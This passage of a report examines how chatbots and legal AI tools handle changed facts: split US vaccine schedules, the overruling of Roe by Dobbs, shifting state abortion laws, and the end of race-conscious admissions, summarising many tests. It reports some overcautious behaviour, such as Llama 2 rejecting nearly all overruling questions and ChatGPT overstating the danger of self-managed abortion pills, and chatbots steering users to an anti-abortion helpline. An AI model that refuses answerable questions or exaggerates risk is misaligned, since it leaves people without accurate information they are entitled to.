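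The people who run a chatbot can also change its answers quickly, even when the facts have not changed. The America.gov chatbot at first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that someone restricted it within hours of its launch. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that it stopped answering certain political questions but kept correcting some of the president's other claims. The restrictions concerned politics, not vaccines, but they mean that any test of the chatbot's health answers holds only for the day of the test.

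Evidence on which authorities commercial chatbots cite comes mostly from before the split. KFF's Hagere Yilma asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about the same 11 false health claims in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024, and Washington and Yilma, in *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, describe how the references shifted:

| Chatbot | Late 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Named bodies such as the CDC only on COVID-19 and vaccines | Named specific bodies on a wider range of topics |
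| Gemini | Named specific bodies for most questions | Gave general links, and only for some questions |
| Copilot | Cited public health bodies, with links to news and research as well | The same |

ChatGPT and Gemini thus moved in opposite directions in less than a year. These are one user's observations, and Washington and Yilma warn against generalising from them. In 2024, the CDC and the AAP usually agreed on vaccines, so it made little difference to a parent which one a chatbot cited. Repeating the exercise now would be more informative, particularly with questions about the vaccine schedule instead of false claims.

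Two tests from 2026 found that chatbots generally supported vaccination. Laily (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and the medical chatbot Docus all took a neutral or favourable position, in line with the scientific consensus. However, a favourable position can fit either schedule. In October, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) described an informal test at a University of Pennsylvania research centre. ChatGPT strongly recommended the measles vaccine and cited the CDC's advice of two doses, at 12 to 15 months and at 4 to 6 years. When asked for arguments against vaccinating to give a doctor, it suggested bringing the child's medical history instead.

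Measles was a poor test of which authority ChatGPT follows, because the CDC kept the measles vaccine on its shorter list and the AAP also recommends it. A question about flu or rotavirus vaccines would have been a better test, since the two authorities disagree on those.

### Three ways for a model to answer

A developer could have its model follow the federal government. Many Americans mean the CDC when they ask what is "recommended", and the developer wouldn't have to choose between experts. Federal recommendations have practical effects too. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* explains that before 2025 ACIP's advice helped determine which vaccines insurers and public programmes paid for. But the federal position changed in January, March and August 2026, so a model that follows it without searching will often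 be behind. Such a model would also repeat the CDC's current claims about autism to parents who have no reason to doubt them.

Following the professional bodies avoids both problems. The AAP's advice on flu has stayed the same, so even a model with an old cutoff can give it correctly. Patients also tend to trust their own doctors more than the CDC for vaccine information (83% versus 57% of adults in a July 2025 KFF poll). However, a parent who asks about "the recommended schedule" would not learn that the government disagrees, and if they then looked at the CDC's website, they might conclude that the chatbot was out of date or biased. Kennedy has accused the AAP of serving the vaccine makers that donate to it, and some users would see a model that always follows the academy as taking a political position.

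The remaining option is to report both, with dates. For the flu question, the answer could be: "The AAP recommends a yearly flu vaccine for every child from six months. The CDC did too until January 2026, when it left the decision to parents and doctors. A judge halted that change in March, and the government appealed." A parent can check each of these statements, but the answer is longer and requires current information on two schedules instead of one. Reporting both can also make the evidence look evenly divided when it isn't. ChatGPT did this in KFF's first round, when it described the use of ivermectin against COVID-19 as still under debate.

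Reporting both positions is the best of these options when the question names no authority, as long as the model also explains what the evidence supports. If the parent asks what the CDC recommends, the model should give the CDC's recommendation. It can't just leave the rest to the doctor, because about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to figures in Axios. A model that cannot search should also give the date its information ends, because "a judge halted that change" may stop being true with the next ruling.

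## Did models say Roe v. Wade was still the law after Dobbs?

The Supreme Court's latest ruling on the US Constitution binds every other court in the country, whereas American health authorities can disagree about vaccines. After the Court decided Dobbs on 24 June 2022, the only correct answer to whether the Constitution protects a right to abortion was no.

### From Roe to Dobbs

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Court struck down a Texas law that banned abortion except to save the woman's life. It held that the Constitution protects a woman's right to choose an abortion. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court kept the right but changed the test for restrictions. Until a fetus could survive outside the womb, a state could regulate abortion as long as it did not impose an "undue burden", meaning a substantial obstacle to a woman seeking an abortion. The Court upheld a 24-hour waiting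 period under this test, but states still could not ban abortion before that point in pregnancy.

*Dobbs* was about a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks, well before a fetus can survive outside the womb. The Court upheld the law and overruled both *Roe* and *Casey*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution does not mention abortion and that a right to it has no deep roots in the country's history. The dissenting justices replied that the right followed from the Constitution's protection of liberty, and that only the Court's membership had changed. The ruling left legislatures, mostly those of the states, to decide whether to ban abortion.

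| Period | Federal constitutional right to abortion? | Test for restrictions before the fetus can survive outside the womb |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 1992 | Yes | Depended on the trimester of pregnancy |
| 1992 to 23 June 2022 | Yes | Undue burden |
| Since 24 June 2022 | No | Rational basis |

Under rational basis review, a law stands if the legislature could reasonably have thought it served a legitimate purpose. A model can therefore be out of date either by saying that the constitutional right to abortion still exists or by applying the older undue burden test.

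### GPT-4's answer

The New Yorker reported in 2023 that "according to GPT-4, abortion is still a constitutional right." The law firm Manatt quoted that sentence and then asked GPT-4 the same question. The model replied that the Supreme Court "has recognized that a woman has a constitutional right to choose" an abortion. The answer described *Roe* but did not mention *Dobbs*.

GPT-4 gave the correct year for *Roe* and summarised the Texas law accurately. Its sentence about the Court is also true as history, since the Court did once recognise the right. But someone who asks whether abortion is a constitutional right wants to know about the present, and the answer didn't indicate that anything had changed since 1973. Someone living in a state that had banned abortion after *Dobbs* could have misunderstood what was legal there.

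GPT-4's answer was clearly outdated. The model based it on *Roe*, so it had not simply guessed wrong on a yes-or-no question, and two separate tests produced the same error. The tests do not show how often GPT-4 made this error or whether it would have answered differently if the question had included the date.

### Fifty questions about the Supreme Court

In January 2023, SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court, tested ChatGPT more broadly, with 50 questions about the Court's rulings, justices, history and procedure (Romoser, *No, Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not dissent in Obergefell*). ChatGPT got 21 right and 26 wrong, and gave three answers that were true but incomplete or potentially misleading. SCOTUSblog left out current cases because the chatbot had little information about events after 2021, so the test did not cover *Dobbs*, then seven months old.

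Most of the errors Romoser describes were ordinary. ChatGPT claimed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, but she had joined the majority. It also invented a justice, "James F. West", and said that the House had impeached him in 1933.

One error does look like an outdated answer. ChatGPT said Donald Trump had appointed two justices, which was correct from October 2018 until Amy Coney Barrett joined the Court in October 2020. Romoser at first suspected the training cutoff, but Barrett was appointed before it, and ChatGPT corrected itself when prompted about her. The model may have learned of Barrett's appointment in training but defaulted to the older answer. It may also have followed the hint, since it also wavered when questioned about Ginsburg.

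Two years later, SCOTUSblog put the same questions to three newer OpenAI models (*We're not there to provide entertainment. We're there to decide cases*, 2025).

| Model | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, January 2023 | 21 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 29 |
| o3-mini, March 2025 | 36 |
| o1, March 2025 | 45 |

The top-scoring model, o1, was less up to date than GPT-4o. It said the Supreme Court had no formal ethics code of its own, which had been true until November 2023. Only GPT-4o said that the Court had adopted one. GPT-4o also accurately described *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, a gun-rights ruling from the day before *Dobbs*. It lost points partly because its long answers included errors in details that nobody had asked for, such as a made-up quotation from Chief Justice John Roberts. ChatGPT could search the web by then, and SCOTUSblog does not state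 whether search was on, so GPT-4o's newer facts may not have come from its training.

### Why models struggle with overruled cases

When the Supreme Court overrules a case, the text of the old opinion stays the same. Lawyers use citators, services that flag how later courts have treated each case. If a model learns from the opinion's text alone, its training data doesn't include these flags. Older text can also outweigh newer text in the training data, as with revised medical guidelines.

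*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on American court decisions. On Supreme Court cases, the models made the fewest errors about rulings from the second half of the twentieth century and more about the oldest and newest. Three of the four also made far fewer errors about roughly the most prominent tenth of cases, as measured by their place in the citation network. *Roe* is a famous case from 1973, so it's the kind of ruling on which these models were most accurate. The sample ended in 2015, so it did not include *Dobbs*, which is also famous but was still very new.

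Dahl and colleagues also asked the models what year the Court had overruled each of 279 cases, and counted only the exact year as correct. As a check, they asked the same question about 1,000 cases that the Court had never overruled. For those cases, a model should have rejected the question or declined to give a year.

| Model | Wrong answer about an overruled case | Gave a year for a case never overruled |
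|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 53.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 85.8% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 97.2% | 2.7% |

Showing GPT-4 a few worked examples lowered its error rate on the overruled cases to 72.5%. The cases were overruled between 1810 and 2022, so the models' training cutoffs can explain very few of these errors.

Neither column directly measures how often a model treats an overruled case as current law. The question about the year already includes the fact that the Court overruled the case, and an answer of 2021 for *Roe* would be marked wrong even though it correctly treats the case as overruled. The check on the other 1,000 cases is more informative. GPT-4 invented an overruling for more than half of them, so it often failed to identify which cases were still good law. Llama 2 did well only because it rejected nearly every question of this kind, sometimes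 by denying that a real case existed.

The error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would answer a question about abortion, because these four models are now old and most of the 279 cases are far more obscure than *Roe*.

### Giving the model the ruling

A model might do better if it could read the decision that overruled the old case. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, using 236 Supreme Court rulings that had expressly overruled at least one earlier case. They gave five models the full text of each ruling, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which cases it had overruled, whether it had overruled a particular earlier case, and whether that earlier case had overruled the later ruling. The answer to the last question is always no, because a court can only overrule a decision that already exists.

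| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

The marking was strict enough that, for *Dobbs*, a model that named *Roe* but omitted *Casey* would have scored nothing. Some errors were much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that a 1914 ruling had overruled a case from 1925.

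GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in different ways when asked to confirm that a case had been overruled. GPT-5 wrongly denied it in 55 cases and answered "unknown" in three, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" in 131. A lawyer would probably prefer "unknown", since it at least shows that the answer needs checking.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on simple rules of thumb, such as comparing dates, instead of understanding the opinions. The high scores in the last column fit this conclusion but are weak evidence for it, because the correct answer there was always "false". In the middle column it was always "true", so a model that answered "false" to everything would score 100% in the last column and 0% in the middle one. Qwen3's scores are close to that. Its near-total failure on rulings that state the overruling outright may also have had a more ordinary cause, such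 as trouble with long documents or the required answer format.

GPT-5 did best on modern rulings. It named every overruled case in 82.5% of those since 1954, the period that includes *Dobbs*, compared with 53.8% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35.3% of the 17 earlier ones. Still, the study suggests that retrieving the right ruling does not guarantee that a model will work out which older cases it overruled. The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

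### Legal research tools that missed Dobbs

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal publishers in the United States, sell lawyers AI tools that search the publishers' own databases before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions between March and May 2024, nearly two years after *Dobbs*. One question was when the undue burden standard applies in abortion cases. The correct answer is that the standard no longer applies under the federal Constitution.

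In a trial run that Magesh and colleagues left out of their scores, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI applied the *Casey* test as if it were current law. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes the test and had not itself been overturned. It also displayed a symbol beside *Reynolds* indicating that later courts had treated the decision favourably, so a lawyer who checked only whether the cited case was still good law would have found nothing wrong.

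Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake despite having better sources. It stated that the undue burden standard applies to state abortion regulations before viability, and cited three articles from the company's own database. All three discuss the end of *Roe* and *Casey*, and one has the words "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

Lexis+ AI relied on a valid case whose description of the law was outdated, while Ask Practical Law AI found current articles and contradicted them. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may follow a rule that was common in its training text even when the retrieved documents don't support it, which could explain Ask Practical Law AI's error. The question may also have misled the tools by implying that the standard still applied somewhere, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because agreeing with a user's mistake contributed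 to few of the errors in the study.

The tools also relied on overruled cases in subjects other than abortion. Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California case on searching a driver's car for identification, as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. Thomson Reuters's other tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, several times repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool removes citations to cases flagged as bad law but keeps the sentences based on them, which would make outdated statements harder to catch.

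The tools could also get such changes right. Lexis+ AI detected that one question relied on an outdated deadline for fraud-related lawsuits, and it cited the amended statute.

Magesh and colleagues call an answer a hallucination if it is false or its source doesn't support it, so the term covers both outdated answers and ordinary errors. By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and the Westlaw tool on 33%. One cause was reliance on a source that did not apply because it came from the wrong court or jurisdiction, concerned a different statute, or had been overruled. This contributed to 38% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% from the Westlaw tool, or roughly 6% to 8% of each tool's answers. Only some of those answers involved overruled law.

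The questions were deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply to everyday legal work. LexisNexis also released a new version of its tool after the test. But the *Casey* answers show that a search-enabled product could miss one of the most widely reported rulings in the Court's history.

### What a correct answer contains

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter way to mark legal answers, which they call "legal warrant". An answer's source must exist and support the claim. It must also apply to the user's situation, be current on the date in question and have the legal force that the answer gives it. One of their examples asks whether *Casey*'s test still controls challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026. They wrote three possible answers themselves to show how the marking would work:

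| Answer | Source real and relevant? | Claim supported by current law? | Useful response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, restrictions are unconstitutional if they impose an undue burden | Yes | No | No |
| Constitutional law is too controversial to summarise | Yes | Yes, but it says almost nothing | No |
| No, *Dobbs* overruled *Roe* and *Casey*, though state rules may differ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The correct answer includes the name of the ruling that changed the law, the fact that the change concerns the federal Constitution, and a warning that a state's constitution or statutes may still protect abortion. Without that warning, a user could mistakenly take "no constitutional right" to mean that abortion is illegal everywhere.

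A check for real and relevant sources would have missed the error in GPT-4's 2023 answer, because *Roe* exists and is about abortion but was no longer current. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend keeping old questions in a test, with their dates, after the law changes. For a question dated 2021, the *Casey* answer would be correct, and a model that brought up *Dobbs* would be wrong.

The example doesn't show how often models fail, because no model wrote any of the answers. The question also contains two strong hints, the year and the word "still", which someone asking about abortion might well leave out.

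### Do the models of 2026 still make this mistake?

No model released in 2026 was asked directly in these tests whether *Roe* was still the law, so they don't show whether any current model still gives GPT-4's answer. That answer seems unlikely to be common, because journalists, lawyers and courts wrote a great deal about *Dobbs* in the years before the newest models' cutoffs.

Mistakes like those of the legal research tools may be more persistent, because they depend on a detail of the old law rather than the widely reported fact that *Roe* was overruled. They can also be hard to detect. The federal Constitution allows a state to require a 24-hour wait before an abortion under both *Casey* and *Dobbs*, so a model asked about such a law could answer correctly while still applying the overruled test. Asking about a ban at 15 weeks would expose the error, because *Dobbs* allows a ban that *Casey*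 ruled out.

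## How well do models state the abortion laws that followed Dobbs?

*Dobbs* settled whether the federal Constitution protects abortion, but most people who ask a chatbot about abortion probably want to know what they can do in their own state. That depends on state law, which in some places has changed several times since 2022, so a model can describe *Dobbs* accurately and still give the wrong answer.

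### How one national rule became fifty state rules

Until 2022, states could not ban abortion before viability, the point when a fetus can survive outside the womb, usually at around 24 weeks. Thirteen states had passed trigger laws that would ban most abortions if the Supreme Court abandoned that rule. After *Dobbs*, those laws could take effect. Some other states set limits, such as six or 12 weeks, and others passed new protections for abortion.

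Opponents of the bans then sued in state courts. Judges blocked some bans, and higher courts reinstated some of those. Voters also changed the law through ballot measures. In November 2024, abortion-rights campaigners won in seven states and lost in Florida, Nebraska and South Dakota (Fortune, 2024). The win in Nevada had no immediate effect because voters had to approve the amendment again in 2026.

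A state where abortion is legal may have a shield law, which protects its doctors from other states' prosecutors if the doctors mail abortion pills to patients in states with bans. The pills are then available where the patient lives even though abortion is still illegal there, so "Is abortion legal in Texas?" and "Can someone in Texas get an abortion?" are different questions. Several states have asked the US Supreme Court to strike down shield laws, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights, a legal advocacy group.

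### Missouri from 2022 to 2026

Missouri's trigger law took effect on the day of *Dobbs* and banned all abortions except in medical emergencies (The 19th, 2025). In November 2024, 51.6% of voters voted to add a right to abortion to the state constitution (certified count from Ballotpedia, *Missouri Right to Reproductive Freedom Amendment (2024)*). But the vote did not remove the ban by itself, and supporters still planned to sue to have the ban struck down (KCUR, 2024).

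A judge blocked the ban that December and the state's licensing rule for clinics in February 2025. The Missouri Supreme Court reversed both orders in May because the judge had applied the wrong legal test, according to the Guttmacher Institute's *State Policy Trends 2025 Full-Year Analysis*. In July the judge blocked the ban again. Surgical abortions could resume, but KCUR (2025) reported that abortion pills remained unavailable from providers in the state.

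That changed on 18 June 2026, when the same judge struck down most of the remaining restrictions. Patients still had to see a doctor in person before getting a prescription for the pills (Spoerre, 2026, *Missouri judge strikes down nearly all state abortion regulations*). The state appealed on 10 July (Shiner, 2026, *Missouri files appeal in recent abortion ruling to state’s Supreme Court*). In November, voters rejected a new ban.

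| From | Is abortion before viability legal in Missouri? | Do the state's clinics offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2022 | Only in a medical emergency | No |
| 5 November 2024 | Voters have approved a right to it, but the ban is still in force | No |
| 20 December 2024 | Yes, while a court order blocks the ban | Not yet |
| 14 February 2025 | Yes, on the same condition | Surgical abortions resume |
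| 27 May 2025 | Only in a medical emergency | No |
| 3 July 2025 | Yes, while a new court order blocks the ban | Surgical abortions can resume |
| 18 June 2026 | Yes | Surgical, with pills from the following week |
| 3 November 2026 | Yes, and voters have rejected a new ban | Both |

If a model had learned only about the 2022 ban, its answer would have become outdated in December 2024, been correct again for five weeks in the early summer of 2025, and then become outdated again.

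The first question is easier than the second for models in use in late 2026. Abortion has been legal in Missouri since July 2025, well before the training cutoffs of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. But both cutoffs fall before the June 2026 ruling, so a closed-book answer from either model could still send someone out of state for pills that a Missouri clinic now prescribes.

The names of ballot measures can also cause confusion. Missouri's 2024 amendment protecting abortion and the 2026 proposal to ban it were both called Amendment 3. About 55% of voters rejected the 2026 proposal (Spoerre, 2026, *Missouri rejected another abortion ban. Republicans say they’re not giving up*). A model that has learned that Amendment 3 protects abortion could mistake news of the 2026 defeat for the end of that protection.

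Models that search the web can still misstate the law, because recent pages can contain outdated or mistaken law. Salon's *AI's abortion misinformation problem* (August 2026) describes abortion in Missouri as highly restricted, with limited exceptions for medical emergencies. By then, a court had been blocking the ban for over a year. The Center for Reproductive Rights dates enforcement of the trigger ban to 2019, three years before *Dobbs* overturned *Roe*.

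### A pilot test in three states

In *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the abortion laws of three states. Alabama was one of 12 states with a total ban. Pennsylvania allowed abortion until 24 weeks, with many restrictions. New Jersey was one of nine states with no ban or time limit.

The researchers based six prompts on questions posted on Reddit. Three were about waiting periods for a D&C, a surgical procedure that doctors use for some abortions and for other purposes. The other three were about restrictions on abortion, each more detailed than the last. The researchers ran each prompt three times per state and model, clearing the chat history each time, which gave 108 long answers. They also ran four of the prompts with an instruction to answer only yes or no, which gave another 72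 answers.

| Criterion for the long answers | What counted against an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Any false or misleading statement about the state's law | 34% incorrect |
| Completeness | Leaving out any relevant item in the answer key | 45% incomplete |
| Consistency | Any difference in content or cited sources across the three runs | 19% of the 36 sets consistent |

The 19% partly reflects how strictly the answers were marked. Gemini's three answers to one question about Pennsylvania had much the same content, but the first cited six sources, the second none and the third one, so the set counted as inconsistent. Encarnación and Metaxa acknowledge that this may seem to lower the figure artificially, but argue that people who ask the same question about their rights should get the same sources.

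Whether an answer was complete depended heavily on how much law there was to list. Of the 49 incomplete answers, 47 were about Alabama or Pennsylvania. The other two were about New Jersey, which had almost nothing to list but had the most incorrect answers. Encarnación and Metaxa quote one in which ChatGPT wrongly said that New Jersey has a mandatory 24-hour waiting period.

The yes-or-no scores are harder to interpret. Whether someone in Alabama must wait for a D&C depends on whether it is for an abortion, so the researchers accepted only a refusal to answer without more information, even though the prompt told the models to answer yes or no. The models scored 50% for Pennsylvania, the same as if they had answered the two clear questions correctly and given a yes or no to the two ambiguous ones.

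This was a small pilot study, and it didn't sort the errors by cause. Some incorrect answers may have stated an old law. The New Jersey waiting period looks more like an ordinary error. Neighbouring Pennsylvania does require a 24-hour wait, so the model may have applied Pennsylvania's rule to New Jersey.

### All fifty states

Encarnación and Metaxa planned to extend the test to every state. An unfinished analysis posted online, possibly from that project, covers answers that OpenAI and Gemini models gave in March and April 2025. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about time limits, pregnancies after an assault, travel to another state and telemedicine, repeating each question three times.

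Of 37,200 search-enabled answers, about 74% were correct. In five states, the models were wrong more than half the time. The type of law made a large difference:

| State's law at the time | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No time limit | 94% |
| Limit at 24 weeks or viability | 75% |
| Total ban | 61% |
| Limit at six weeks | 52% |

On six-week limits, the models' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They may not have known these laws, or they may have tended to answer yes however the question was worded. They answered yes to 78% of the questions asking whether an abortion was allowed and 69% of those asking whether it was prohibited.

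Gemini's results in the 15 states with the strictest laws fit this explanation. It scored between 46% and 55% in each, with search-enabled and closed-book answers combined, which is about what a model would get by answering yes to both kinds of question. Gemini may have answered this way because even strict bans have exceptions, which make a bare yes or no misleading. OpenAI's model averaged 66% in the same states.

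A score far below 50% is more informative because it means that a model kept giving the same wrong answer. OpenAI's model was right only 11% of the time about North Dakota, where a judge had struck down a near-total ban in September 2024. It was right 24% of the time about Wisconsin, where clinics had resumed abortions in 2023 after a judge found that an 1849 law did not ban them. Both results are consistent with a model repeating earlier law. The search-enabled answers about Missouri, where the ban was on hold at the time, were correct 48% of the time.

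Other results make it less likely that outdated knowledge of the law was the main cause of the errors. The models were no less accurate on the states that voted on abortion in 2024, as a group, than on the rest. Accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with search, and on telemedicine it fell from 83% to 66%, though there were few questions on that subject. If the models had mostly lacked recent news, search should have helped more, unless it often returned old pages or the models misread current ones.

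The answer key may also account for some errors. On questions about assault, the models scored only 38% for California, even though it is one of the states that protect abortion most strongly. The analysis attributes the low score to rules about which employers' insurance plans cover abortion. But a model that told a Californian an abortion was legal would have been right about the law, even if the person's insurance didn't cover it.

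### Another state's rule, or an old one?

A list of current laws is not enough to tell whether a model's wrong answer is outdated or belongs to another state. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) shows why, using the income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Feng asked two models for three limits in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, a total of 153 items, and changed only the place name between questions.

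Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave another state's current limit for 10 of the items and GPT-5.6 Sol for 25, and each gave the same answer when asked again. These counts exclude numbers that also appear in the state's own records. Counting every wrong answer that matched another state's limit would make the totals three to five times as high, but many of the extra matches were also the state's own limit, either from an earlier year or calculated in another way.

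Abortion law presents the same difficulty. A chatbot that tells someone in Missouri that they must wait 72 hours for an abortion might be giving another state's rule or repeating Missouri's own, which a judge blocked in July 2025.

### Overstated medical risk

People asking whether they can get an abortion often need medical information too, and models can get this wrong for reasons unrelated to *Dobbs*. In a study published in 2024, two researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 65 questions about abortion pills. It described the drugs and their common side effects mostly correctly and called the pills safe when a clinician supervised their use. But it repeatedly described taking them without a clinician as dangerous.

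Evidence available before the model's 2021 cutoff already contradicted that. The World Health Organization had judged self-managed abortion with pills to be safe by 2015 and published guidance on it in 2020. The cutoff therefore doesn't explain ChatGPT's warnings, which were wrong or at least far too strong. The researchers grouped the answers by theme and did not count how many were wrong, so the study gives no error rate. The model is also now several generations old.

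### Where the answers came from

Campaign groups have also tested which organisations chatbots send people to. Their main concern is crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions and which some people mistake for clinics. In early 2025 the watchdog Campaign for Accountability searched Google from the perspective of users in Arizona, Florida and Wisconsin, which require an ultrasound before an abortion. Google's AI summaries presented the scans as a way to make an informed choice and cited pages from crisis pregnancy centres, according to The Star's *Google’s AI Overviews echo anti-abortion messaging, report finds* (2025).

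The same group ran a second test on "abortion pill reversal", an unproven treatment that is supposed to stop an abortion after the first pill. In late August 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Google, Meta AI, Grok and Perplexity two questions about it. Campaign for Accountability (2025) reports that all five gave the number of a helpline run by an anti-abortion organisation in response to at least one question, and that half of all responses gave only that number.

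*AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”* suggests that chatbots do so because hundreds of pages promote the treatment, while only a few medical authorities have published pages that debunk it. Old copies of Wikipedia articles likewise outnumber new ones in training data, but here the more common pages were never correct. A later training cutoff wouldn't help if most of the new pages made the same claim.

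The problem also occurs outside the United States, in countries where *Dobbs* did not change the law. Abortion, Every Day's *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia* describes a 2026 test by the news organisation openDemocracy of four chatbots in Britain, Germany and Italy. Salon reports that openDemocracy found them "nudging" pregnant women towards anti-abortion resources.

Opponents of abortion complain of the reverse bias. The conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked four chatbots what a crisis pregnancy centre was, and objected that three of them recommended or cited Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. Both sides asked only a few questions, and chose ones where they expected to find fault. Planned Parenthood may describe a rival in a partisan way, but offering a helpline for an unproven treatment is a more serious fault, because it is a poor answer to a medical question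 whatever one thinks of abortion.

### What advocates report about the word "ban"

Abortion-rights advocates say that chatbots also leave out options. Amy Merrill of Plan C Pills, which provides information on getting abortion pills, told Salon that some AI tools take a phrase such as "abortion is banned in Texas" to mean that no abortion is available there in any form. The legal support organisation If/When/How and two partner groups say that when they asked Gemini how to get an abortion in a state with a ban, it didn't mention pills by mail from states with shield laws. When asked about Texas, ChatGPT recommended a crisis pregnancy centre.

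These are advocates' reports of single answers, without the model version or the date. They are plausible because ordering pills by mail is common. Spoerre reports an estimated 3,220 abortions by telehealth among Missourians in 2025. Whether leaving pills out is an error depends on the question. "Banned" can be a fair one-word answer about the law in Texas, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether they can still get an abortion. A complete answer would mention both the pills and the legal dispute over them.

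### Signs of improvement

If/When/How and its partners acknowledge that AI tools are getting better. Rebecca Nall, who founded the clinic directory I Need an A, told Salon that she too saw improvement after advocates changed the wording on their websites to influence chatbots. The Guttmacher Institute now writes updates to its map of state laws with AI summaries in mind.

Nall offers an impression rather than a measurement, and newer models might have improved without any help from advocates. A better test would be to ask the models of late 2026 the 50-state questions, with an updated answer key and room to explain their answers. If rewording web pages does work, anyone can do it, including the organisations behind the reversal helpline.

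## How did models handle the end of race-conscious admissions and the changes in corporate diversity programmes?

On 29 June 2023, a year after *Dobbs*, the Supreme Court changed another long-standing rule, this time for the whole country at once. It ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by considering applicants' race. Over the next three years many employers also changed their diversity programmes, mostly for reasons other than the ruling. A model can exaggerate the employers' changes as well as miss them.

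### What *Grutter* allowed and the Harvard ruling ended

The Court had barred racial quotas in admissions since 1978. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), a case about the University of Michigan's law school, it let universities count race in an applicant's favour as one factor among many. They had to read each application individually and show that they could not get a diverse student body without considering race. The same day, in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Court struck down Michigan's undergraduate system, which automatically gave 20 points to every applicant from certain minorities.

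The 2023 ruling ended the race-conscious admissions that *Grutter* had allowed. The majority found that the two universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure, that considering race hurt some applicants and relied on stereotypes, and that the programmes had no end date. The dissenting justices argued that ignoring race in an unequal society would preserve the inequality.

The majority left one opening for universities, which may still consider how race has affected an applicant's life, whether through discrimination or inspiration. If an applicant writes about facing racism, for instance, an admissions officer can give credit for the determination the essay shows, but not for the applicant's race. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) examines this opening.

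It is less clear that the Court overruled *Grutter* than that it overruled *Roe*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Grutter* was overruled "for all intents and purposes", and *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) describes its approach as overruled. But the majority never said so outright, so the opinion itself doesn't give a model a plain statement to learn from, as *Dobbs* does.

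### Two drafts of a court opinion

*A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (Fagan, 2025) describes trying GPT-4 on this subject after the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions. The ruling came almost two years after the model's training cutoff.

Fagan, a law professor in Houston, told GPT-4 to act as a federal appeals judge and draft an opinion deciding an invented case. In the case, a university selects students with an algorithm that explicitly uses race as a variable. A student sues for racial discrimination, loses and appeals.

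GPT-4 applied *Grutter* and accepted that the university had a compelling interest in a diverse student body. But it concluded that the university hadn't proved the algorithm used race as narrowly as *Grutter* required, because nobody could see how much weight the algorithm gave to race and the result might be a hidden quota. The student won, and the case went back to the lower court.

The student should also win under the 2023 ruling, so a tester who checked only the verdict would have marked the draft correct. But the draft's reasoning was outdated, and a university that relied on it might think it could keep the race variable by making the algorithm more transparent.

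Fagan then switched on GPT-4's plug-ins, including one with web access, and told it to use recent Supreme Court opinions, naming the Harvard case. GPT-4 replied that it would, but that its training had ended in September 2021 and might not cover later developments. Its new draft cited the Harvard case but still permitted the use of race. Fagan reports this result but does not print the draft.

The invented case is a flawed changed-answer question because the student would probably have won in 2021 too. An algorithm that gives race a fixed weight looks more like the points system in *Gratz* than the individual review in *Grutter*. The second draft may therefore contain an ordinary error as well as an outdated rule. A better question would have described a university whose staff read every application and treated race as one factor among many, which was lawful until June 2023.

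### Why did the second draft permit the use of race?

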